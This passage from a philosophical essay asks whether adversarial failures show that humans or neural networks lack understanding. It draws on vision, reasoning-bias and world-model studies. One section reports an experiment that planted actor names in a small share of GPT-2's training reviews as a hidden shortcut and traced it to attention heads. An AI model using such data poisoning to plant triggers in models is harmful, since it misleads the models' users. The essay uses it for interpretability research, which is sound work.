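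Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals, and 22 were less accurate on them than on the upside-down controls. When the picture showed neither animal, people chose the attack's target more often than they would have by chance. But the effect was small. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that accuracy fell by less than 10%, and people with unlimited time generally still see the original animal.

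Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller changes. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of altered copies of the same photograph. Both copies might show an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and people had to say which looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 brightness steps, they picked the copy altered towards the named category on 52% of trials, while a network picked it on 85.3%.

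To see how far apart these figures are, imagine that the attack decides a share $s$ of the trials and a coin toss decides the rest. The attack's favourite then wins on a share

$$s+\frac{1-s}{2}$$

of all trials. This gives $s$ = 4% for people and about 71% for the network. Even the 4% doesn't consist of mistakes, because neither omelette is a cat and people had to choose one. When they simply had to name what was in a single altered picture, they made few errors. The experiment therefore shows that people are sensitive to these changes, which is less than premise 2 needs.

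Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used networks trained to resist attacks to find changes to pictures of animals, then showed people the changed pictures for a fifth of a second and asked them to choose among nine kinds of animal. About 90% of the answers did not name the original animal. When the researchers designed the changes to make people see a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes of the same size had hardly any effect if they were random or came from an ordinary network. The typical change was about 8% of the range from black to white, compared with less than 1% in the pictures that AlexNet classified as "ostrich".

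If someone alters a picture of a dog until most people see a cat, it may have become a picture of a cat, and then "cat" is the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues therefore rely on viewers with no time limit to judge whether a picture still shows the same thing. By that standard, no attack could fool these viewers, because whatever they see is correct. Elsayed and colleagues recognise that anyone who wants to fool such viewers will need another way to decide what a picture shows.

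People may also have weaknesses that nobody has found, since attackers can search a network for weaknesses far more thoroughly than they can search a person. Reznik and colleagues found that their four robust classifiers agreed with people on 65–72% of judgements about pictures aimed at other classifiers, but only about half the time on pictures aimed at the robust classifiers themselves. Experiments on people have so far mostly used pictures aimed at networks. Veerabadran and colleagues also mention a theoretical argument that any classifier, human or machine, must have adversarial examples if it makes some mistakes on noisy or naturally varied pictures.

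### The Moses illusion

Questions of fact are better for the argument, because their right answers don't depend on how the questions seem to people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people say "two", although many of them know that Noah took the animals.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, tested this "Moses illusion" on 914 people in four experiments. In the second, 200 people answered 40 questions, half of which contained a wrong name or detail. The researchers warned them that some questions were impossible to answer, and every question included an option for saying so. People got about 17 of the 20 undistorted questions right but only about 6.5 of the 20 distorted ones. On more than half of the distorted questions, they gave the answer that would have been right without the distortion.

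The researchers then asked about the facts directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the Ark. People had fallen for 52% of the distorted questions about facts they turned out to know. In another experiment, money helped only a little. People who won or lost 30 cents per answer fell for 8.1 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 9.6 for people with nothing at stake.

The wrong name has to be chosen carefully, since the illusion disappeared in the original 1981 study when the question mentioned Nixon instead of Moses. So these questions are adversarial inputs in a plain sense, but they exploit the opposite weakness from altered pixels. A classifier that calls a spaniel an ostrich has changed an answer it should have kept, while a person who says "two" has failed to change her answer when the question changed. A condition that required success on every input would cover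 both kinds of error.

The Ark questions arguably test attention to names and have little to do with understanding, but attacks on pixels arguably have little to do with understanding either. A reader who knows the story of the flood can explain why the animals were on the Ark and what would have happened to them otherwise. She clearly understands this even if she missed a wrong name, and even if a questioner could fool her with a new one every day.

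Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, examined whether people still miss such errors in their own field. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite their work as showing that expertise weakens the illusion. We would expect this if better understanding usually brings more robustness, but it doesn't show that understanding requires robustness.

### Belief bias

Judging whether an argument is valid seems closer to understanding than remembering who built a boat is. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* gives two example arguments with made-up words. In the first, no ice cream is a von, and some vons are hot, so some ice cream is not hot. In the second, no expensive thing is a met, and some mets are diamonds, so some diamonds are not expensive.

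The second argument is valid. Some diamonds are mets, and no met is expensive, so those diamonds aren't expensive. The first is invalid, because its premises imply that some hot things are not ice cream, but all ice cream could still be hot. People are nevertheless more likely to accept the first because its conclusion is believable, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

*Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?* reports that people judged syllogisms correctly in 99% of cases when belief agreed with logic and in 55% when the two conflicted. It cites an earlier study that found 97% and 43%. Guessing would have given 50%, since the only possible answers were yes and no.

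These figures alone don't show that people understand validity and then fail under attack. Someone with no grasp of logic who judged conclusions only by whether they were believable would score 100% when belief and logic agree. Perhaps many people rely on this shortcut, much as the language model BERT relied on shared words.

Other experiments make that less likely. Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019), in *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, found that a subtle change to the instructions greatly improved accuracy, even among people with no training in logic. Better instructions would not help much if people had no ability to judge validity. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* describes studies in which people had to judge quickly whether a conclusion was believable. They were slower and made more errors when its believability conflicted with its logical validity, so they seem to register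 validity even when nobody asks about it.

If so, many people have some grasp of validity even though an opponent who picks the right subject matter can make them fail about half the time. We could explain these failures as a matter of performance rather than competence, but then we have to accept the same explanation for models.

### Fewer errors and larger changes

People are far harder to fool with altered pictures than ordinary neural networks are. Someone who thinks understanding requires robustness can therefore drop the demand for perfect robustness and set a threshold that people meet and these networks don't.

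It is hard to find a robustness threshold that works for more than pictures. In Speckmann and Unkelbach's experiment, changing a name or detail in the questions cut people's scores from 86% to 32%. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and the best robust classifier in Bunzel's comparison both stayed above 75% under attack. These tasks are too different to rank people against the two systems, and the distorted questions, unlike the other attacks, change the correct answer. But a single threshold low enough to include the people would also include both systems, though it would still exclude the ordinary network that got no pictures right under attack.

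The size of the change is also a doubtful basis for a threshold. Gaziv and colleagues found that the change had to be about twice as large for people as for one kind of robust network to cause the same amount of disruption. Part of this human advantage may come from eyesight. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that some attacks make changes too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. A person can't be fooled by a change that never reaches her, so resisting it doesn't show that she understands the picture. Dujmović and colleagues reply that eyesight can't be the main explanation, because networks also fail after changes that anyone can see, such as a new colour or pose. This seems right, and it means that people and networks do differ in what they rely on to recognise things.

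### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone also tested whether people can make sense of the machine's mistakes. They told participants that a machine had labelled some strange pictures and asked them to guess its answers. Most of the pictures in their first experiments were abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled with high confidence as things like "bagel" or "pinwheel". When people chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's label 74% of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88% of people picked the machine's label more often than chance, and the result was similar when the researchers simply asked "What is this?"

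The 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because chance agreement with 48 labels is one picture in 48, so a participant who matched the machine on two pictures counted as beating chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% of blindfolded participants would have passed by the same method. On average, people agreed with the machine on about 10% of the pictures, or five out of 48. In new experiments, Dujmović and colleagues offered four labels that all shared some obvious feature with the picture, such as an orange curve, and agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. For some new pictures that looked like television static, agreement was no better than chance.

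Even the original results would do little to support the parity argument. A person who guesses that a machine would call an orange blob a bagel hasn't mistaken the blob for a bagel. Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish looking *like* something from looking *to be* that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. The classifiers they tested had to pick from a fixed list with no label for mere resemblance, which may account for some of their strange answers. It doesn't explain why a classifier calls an altered spaniel an ostrich, because "spaniel" was on the list.

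### Correcting a mistake

The most promising difference between people and classifiers is that people can often correct their mistakes. Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark will usually take it back if we ask, "Are you sure it was Moses?" Someone who glimpsed a spider and called it a snake can look again. An ordinary image classifier turns each picture into a label in one pass and keeps no record of having done so. Perhaps understanding allows for errors but requires the ability to notice and correct them.

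Hills's account already includes something like this, since one of the six abilities she requires is following someone else's explanation. Suppose we explain to a baker that his loaf stayed flat because he forgot the yeast, and he can't see what yeast has to do with it. He lacks this ability. A baker who also forgot the yeast but sees his mistake as soon as we mention it still has the ability.

However, this only supports correction with help, and people are much worse at correcting themselves without it. Speckmann and Unkelbach's participants had a warning, a suitable answer in front of them and sometimes money at stake, and they still missed about half of the errors. According to *Can cognitive psychological research on reasoning enhance the discussion around moral judgments?*, people usually stop to reason about an argument only when its conclusion is unbelievable. An opponent can therefore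 avoid scrutiny by choosing a conclusion that people already accept. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, also report that failing to notice errors harms memory.

Correction may not always come from slow reflection, either. *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025) used a method in which people answer once quickly and again after they have had time to think. It concludes that responses to these questions depend on both correct and incorrect intuitions, so some people may sense from the start that something is wrong.

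A condition that required people to correct *every* error would bring back the worst-case demand, since an opponent could look for errors that survive reflection. Requiring them to correct some errors, given a reasonable hint, is more plausible, but even that may not be necessary. A woman with severe memory loss might forget each answer as soon as she gives it, and so have nothing to correct, but still be able to explain why a heavier weight stretches a spring further. What matters is that she could see what was wrong with a bad answer if we showed it to her.

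### Can models take a second look?

Engineers can give an image classifier something like a second look. Zhou and Firestone note that when an attack makes tiny changes across the whole picture, slightly rotating or rescaling the picture usually restores the original label. A program could therefore label several rotated copies and withdraw its answer if the labels differed. An attacker could respond with changes that still work after rotation, and researchers have already made an orange that a network labels as a power drill from several angles.

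This kind of checking also requires no knowledge of dogs or oranges, and would work equally well on meaningless labels. The person who takes back "two", by contrast, compares the question with what she knows about Moses and Noah. If correcting mistakes is to be a condition of understanding a subject, the corrections should draw on a grasp of that subject.

Language models can in principle do this, though they make many of the same mistakes as people. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that one version of GPT-3 fell for 72% of questions like the one about Moses, such as who designed the Sagrada Familia in Madrid, when the church is in Barcelona. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) found belief bias in most of the models it tested, and *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation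 Stakes are High* (2025) found that models have trouble rejecting false assumptions in users' questions. Anyone who concludes from these failures that models understand nothing has to explain why the same conclusion doesn't follow for people, who fail in the same ways.

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, which a simple classifier can't do. A model can write down the name in the question, Moses, recall that the story is about Noah, and reject the question. It can replace "diamonds" and "expensive" with letters and check the form of the argument. To test whether a model does this, we could follow Speckmann and Unkelbach and first check that it can state the relevant facts, then give it the distorted questions with and without room to reason. If the extra reasoning removed most of the errors, the model would meet the correction condition at least as well as the people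 in their experiments.

Reasoning in words may help less with altered pictures. A person who looks again gets new visual input from a slightly different position, but a model that has already encoded the altered spaniel as an ostrich may only describe the ostrich at greater length and with more confidence, unless it can go back to the picture and crop, blur or rotate it.

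## What can an adversarial failure show if robustness is not a condition?

An adversarial input contains information about what a system's answers depend on, even if understanding doesn't require the system to get that input right. When a bank turns down a loan application, a program can explain the decision by searching for the smallest change to the application that would reverse it, such as an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that attackers solve the same mathematical problem when they look for the smallest change that makes a classifier call a dog an ostrich. The applicant can use the explanation because she knows what income is. A list of 3,000 slightly altered pixel values has no such meaning for people, so researchers have to work out what the network was responding to.

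### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks respond to something real in the pictures. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. Suppose there are two labels, with $y=1$ for "dog" and $y=-1$ for "cat". A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label, which means that for some $\rho>0$

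$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\geq\rho$$

It is *robustly* useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to every picture, so that for some $\gamma>0$

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta\in\Delta}\,y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma$$

In an example with invented numbers, the shape of the ears has an average agreement of 0.8, and no allowed change can lower it by more than 0.1. Its agreement stays at or above 0.7 under attack, so ear shape is robust. A fine texture in the fur has an average agreement of 0.6, but an attacker can lower it by 2 on every picture. Its agreement is then −1.4, so the texture points to the wrong animal. Ilyas and colleagues call a feature like this texture useful but non-robust. Training for accuracy alone does not stop a network from using the texture, because the texture helps it classify ordinary pictures.

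### Learning from mislabelled pictures

To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each training picture in CIFAR-10. They altered each picture very slightly until an ordinary network gave it the new label, then stored it under that label. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship". They trained a second network on these altered pictures alone and tested it on ordinary photographs.

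If the alterations had exploited only meaningless quirks of the first network, the second should have scored about 10%, the same as guessing. When the new labels were random, the second network labelled 63.3% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the originals. In a stricter version, the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog might be relabelled a ship. A network that went by visible shapes would call every ordinary dog a ship and score about 0%, but the second network scored 43.7%. On a selection of ImageNet photographs, it scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% in the stricter version.

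The idea could also explain why the same altered picture often fools several networks, since networks trained on similar pictures would learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks of five different designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by pictures altered to fool the original network.

### Objections to the experiment

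The online journal Distill published several comments on this work, and the researchers answered them in Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), *Discussion and Author Responses*.

Gabriel Goh showed that the alterations could contain faint traces of visible features. A dog with the random label "ship" might have gained a slightly ship-like outline, and a network could learn from thousands of such traces. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this was a main reason for running the stricter version, in which the visible shapes go with the wrong labels. Their reply answers Goh's objection for the 43.7% result, but some of the 63.3% may have come from these traces.

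Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial pictures that fooled one network but not others, and new networks couldn't learn anything useful from them. So some attacks exploit only a network's quirks. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this and said they had never meant to deny it. They had claimed only that adversarial examples would remain even if engineers fixed the quirks.

Eric Wallace objected that the first network had learned from correct labels, so its knowledge could have leaked into the second through the mislabelled pictures. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this could happen only if the alterations involved features that work on ordinary pictures, which was their point. They imagined a network that labels green pictures "frog". A second network that learned from those labels would link green backgrounds with frogs, and would label some ordinary pictures of frogs correctly.

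I think this answer succeeds, but it doesn't show that the second network understands anything. A network that relies on green backgrounds has learned almost nothing about frogs, just as the classifier that relied on grass had learned almost nothing about cows.

### What later studies found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are still useful when networks learn without labels. They trained networks with labels and with three methods that need none, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. They measured how accurately a simple classifier could label pictures from what each network had learned, as a share of the accuracy the same method achieved with the original pictures. On CIFAR-10, robust features preserved at least 79% of the original accuracy with every method, but non-robust features preserved as little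 as 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts for a particular way of training. Both the robust and the non-robust features came from networks trained on labels, so their origin alone doesn't explain the difference between them. If fine texture were as central to how dogs look as their ears are, we would expect it to help a network that fills in missing parts of dog images.

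Other researchers trace the fragility to the overlapping directions in which networks store their features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that a small network became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as this overlap formed. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) studied an artificial task for which they could calculate the correct answer after any change to the input. A network received evidence for several classes and had to name the one with the most. When it had as many internal dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks made it fail without also changing the correct answer. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the directions predicted from the overlaps.

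On this account, the same sign of a dog could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in a network where its direction overlaps with others. Gorton and Lewis also use overlap to explain the mislabelled pictures, suggesting that the alterations activate combinations of features that interfere with useful ones, so a second network can still learn from the pictures. Stevinson and colleagues say that overlap is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary, and much of their evidence comes from simplified networks.

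### Real patterns, noise or artefacts?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, asks what these features are. They could be noise, or real patterns that people can't see. Buckner adds that they could also be artefacts, regular patterns that an instrument produces when it interacts with the world. For example, the horn of a passing train seems to drop in pitch. A naive listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed, but someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to estimate the train's speed.

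Buckner also gives a mathematical example, in which a signal that jumps from −1 to 1 is approximated by adding up smooth waves. Just after the jump, the sum overshoots to about 1.18. Adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but never removes it. The overshoot is a reliable sign that the signal has jumped, but anyone who takes it as the signal's actual height will be wrong.

If the features are noise, part of the network's success comes from accidents in its training pictures, and an attack that exposes those accidents counts against its understanding. But accidents wouldn't help with new photographs, so the experiment with mislabelled pictures makes noise an unlikely explanation for most attacks of this kind.

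Some animals have four kinds of colour receptor and can see differences between colours that look identical to us. If the network's features are likewise real patterns that we can't see, an attacker who alters one has forged evidence about the animal in the image. The network is then like a birdwatcher who misidentifies a bird that somebody has dyed. It may rely too much on one sign, though the sign is real.

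If an adversarial failure comes from an artefact, it is better evidence of how the network processes its inputs than of what it has learned about dogs. Engineers who knew where the artefact came from could correct for it, as a listener can correct for the Doppler effect. Interference between overlapping features looks like an artefact, because it depends on how a network packs its features together. I think this interference is the most plausible explanation of the attacks that Stevinson and colleagues studied, although other attacks may have other causes.

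A feature's success in prediction can't settle which account is right. Buckner compares the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green before 2100 or blue after it. Every emerald we have seen fits "grue" as well as "green", but nobody expects emeralds to be blue in 2101. W. V. Quine suggested that we trust features like green because evolution shaped us to notice features that helped our ancestors survive. As Buckner says, this gives us some reason to trust features that seem natural to us but no reason to reject those that don't. To find out whether to trust a network's strange features, we have to study where they come from.

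### A shortcut that researchers planted

In the experiment in which GPT-2 judged film reviews by actors' names, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025, *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*) knew where the feature came from because they had put it in the training data. They picked one actor to stand for good reviews and another for bad ones, and inserted their names into about 0.3% of nearly 25,000 training reviews. They then tested the model on reviews with the original name, the "good" name and the "bad" name.

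With the original names, the model classified 77% of reviews correctly. Its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% to 54% when they contained the "bad" name, and its accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70% to 33% when they contained the "good" name. In another version, 1% of the training reviews contained a planted name, and the model then misclassified every test review that contained a misleading name.

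Eshuijs and colleagues also traced the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the model that move information between words. These heads responded strongly to the planted names and pushed the model towards a verdict before it had processed the whole review. When the researchers switched off heads of this kind, the names had much less effect, while the model's other judgements changed little.

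The failure exposed this shortcut, but it doesn't show that the model used nothing else. About 99.7% of its training reviews contained no planted name, and the model learned to classify most ordinary reviews correctly. The names seem to have overridden other evidence the model could use.

### A map inside a model that got lost

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi routes in Manhattan. A model had to predict the next turn from the start, the destination and the turns so far. Some models learned from the shortest routes and others from random ones. The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal ones. They chose the replacements at random or, in the adversarial version, used the legal turn that the model ranked lowest. The table gives the share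 of routes that were valid.

| Training routes | No detours | Random, 10% of turns | Random, 75% of turns | Adversarial, 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 74% | 51% |

Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map of Manhattan from the routes produced by the model trained on random walks. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the model had no coherent map of Manhattan.

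Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the same kind of model and found an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell at least 90% of the time from the model's internal activity that the taxi was there. This shows that the information was present but not that the model used it, so they edited the model's record of the taxi's position to place the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model's next turn was usually correct for the new position.

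The model had trouble tracking its position on this map. Its features for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the feature for a wrong intersection can outweigh it. The model may then output a turn that is legal at that intersection but impossible at the real one. A lost driver with a good map makes similar mistakes. The model's errors aren't random, which may be why comparing them with random errors was misleading.

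When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, the model's success rate on their version of the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. This supports their diagnosis, though most of the failures remained. In Queloz and Beckmann's terms, the detours mainly exposed a weak hold rather than a lack of depth.

The model trained on shortest paths also failed, but for a different reason. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections inside it with the same accuracy, so it probably never learned much of a map. Someone who knew only that both models failed under adversarial detours might have judged them the same. On the milder random detours, the shortest-path model had scored 8% and the other model 100%, so the difference was clear before anyone looked inside them.

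### Four questions about a failure

These cases suggest a way to judge what a failure shows about the modest claim that a system's answers under ordinary conditions depend on the right things.

An attack's success alone is weak evidence against the modest claim, because attacks succeed against nearly every ordinary network. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers could fool 99% of networks that depend on the wrong things and 95% of those that depend on the right ones. A successful attack would then multiply the claim's odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so we would need more information to change our minds much.

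The table lists four questions, with a rough judgement of how far each answer should move the odds. Anyone with good data on similar systems should replace these numbers.

| Question | Answer | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Was the correct answer really unchanged? | No, or we can't tell | None, and we set the failure aside |
| | Yes | Multiply by 0.96 and continue |
| Does the error follow a pattern? | It follows an irrelevant cue | Divide by 3 |
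| | It fits a misread question or a side effect of processing | None |
| | We can't find a pattern | None |
| Does the error persist under natural variation? | Yes, often | Divide by 8 |
| | Rarely or never | None |
| Does inspection find the right structure? | Yes, and editing it changes the answers as it should | Multiply by 10 |
| | An irrelevant cue controls most answers | Divide by 10 |
| | The results are unclear | None |

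To check whether the correct answer changed, we can show the altered picture to several people and give them plenty of time. For a reworded question, someone who knows the subject can answer both versions.

To look for a pattern, we need many errors, preferably from attacks that don't choose the wrong answer in advance. A pattern gets only modest weight because it usually just helps us choose the next test, such as swapping actors' names at random.

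Random swaps also give some evidence of whether a system fails under natural variation. This matters a lot, because a system that often fails when nobody is trying to make it fail lacks even average-case robustness. It also matters how often the situation that causes the failure arises. KataGo's weakness with large rings, for example, rarely affects ordinary games and is little evidence of how well it understands other positions.

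Inspection can change our confidence most, provided that the researchers also edit what they find, as they did with the taxi's position. But finding a crude shortcut doesn't settle whether a system understands. Queloz and Beckmann warn against the "heuristic exclusion fallacy", the assumption that a system can't have a sound method if it partly relies on a crude rule of thumb. The rule may be one part of a method that works well as a whole. And if we find nothing, the reason may just be that our tools were poor.

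We should also avoid counting the same discovery twice. If a model's errors follow actors' names and we then find the parts of the model that respond to those names, the second finding mostly repeats the first, so we should use only the larger of the two adjustments.

### A truck labelled as a car

Stevinson and colleagues also attacked networks they had trained on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10. In one example, a slight change to a picture of a truck made a network call it a car. They had built several versions of this network, each of which reduced a picture to a few numbers before choosing among ten labels. Suppose the failure came from the version with five numbers, which labels 87.4% of ordinary pictures correctly. Suppose also that this accuracy makes us 80% confident (odds of 4 to 1) that it recognises trucks mainly by features of trucks.

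**Was the correct answer unchanged?** In the main tests on photographs, no pixel value changed by more than 2 on a scale of 255. Changes of that size hardly affected the people Veerabadran and colleagues tested. The collection also leaves out pickup trucks, which might have been borderline cases. The picture still shows a truck, so the failure counts, and the odds fall to 4 × 0.96 = 3.84.

**Does the error follow a pattern?** The attack did more than raise the score for "car". It also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". The geometry is easiest to see with two numbers per picture. Suppose the ten labels point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, with "truck" at 0°, "car" at 36°, "ship" at 108° and "horse" at 288°. A push from "truck" towards "car" changes the score of a label at angle $\theta$ in proportion to

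$$\cos(\theta-36^\circ)-\cos\theta$$

This is 0.19 for "car" and −0.19 for "truck", but 0.62 for "ship" and −0.62 for "horse". So the score for "ship" rises more than that for "car", but "car" ends up with the highest score because it started much closer to "truck". If each label had a direction at right angles to all the others, the same push would not change the scores for "ship" and "horse".

In the real networks, Stevinson and colleagues used the directions of the labels to predict how attacks would affect labels other than the original and new answers. The average correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.59 with five numbers per picture and 0.89 with two, where the labels overlap more. This pattern looks like a side effect of how the network stores its labels, and nothing in it suggests that the network relied on an irrelevant cue such as the road behind the truck,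 so the odds stay at 3.84.

**Does the error persist under natural variation?** We would make random changes of the same size to this picture and try new photographs of trucks in different light and from different angles. The random noise that Szegedy and colleagues used on their digits did far less damage than deliberate changes, so we might expect the label to stay the same here too. If it nearly always does, and the network labels 88 of 100 new trucks correctly, the odds don't change, because we already took the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures into account. If it instead called half of the new trucks cars, we would divide the odds by 8, which would lower our confidence to about 32%.

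**Does inspection find the right structure?** The directions of the labels help explain how the attack worked, but not which features the network uses to identify a truck. Until researchers test that, the attack should lower our confidence only from 80% to about 79%. They would have to search the network's earlier layers for features that respond to cabs, wheels or trailers and then suppress them. If that stopped the network from labelling ordinary trucks "truck", and suppressing unrelated features didn't, we could multiply the odds by 10, which would raise our confidence to about 97%. If the label turned out to depend mainly on the road, we would divide the odds by 10, which would lower our confidence to about 28%.
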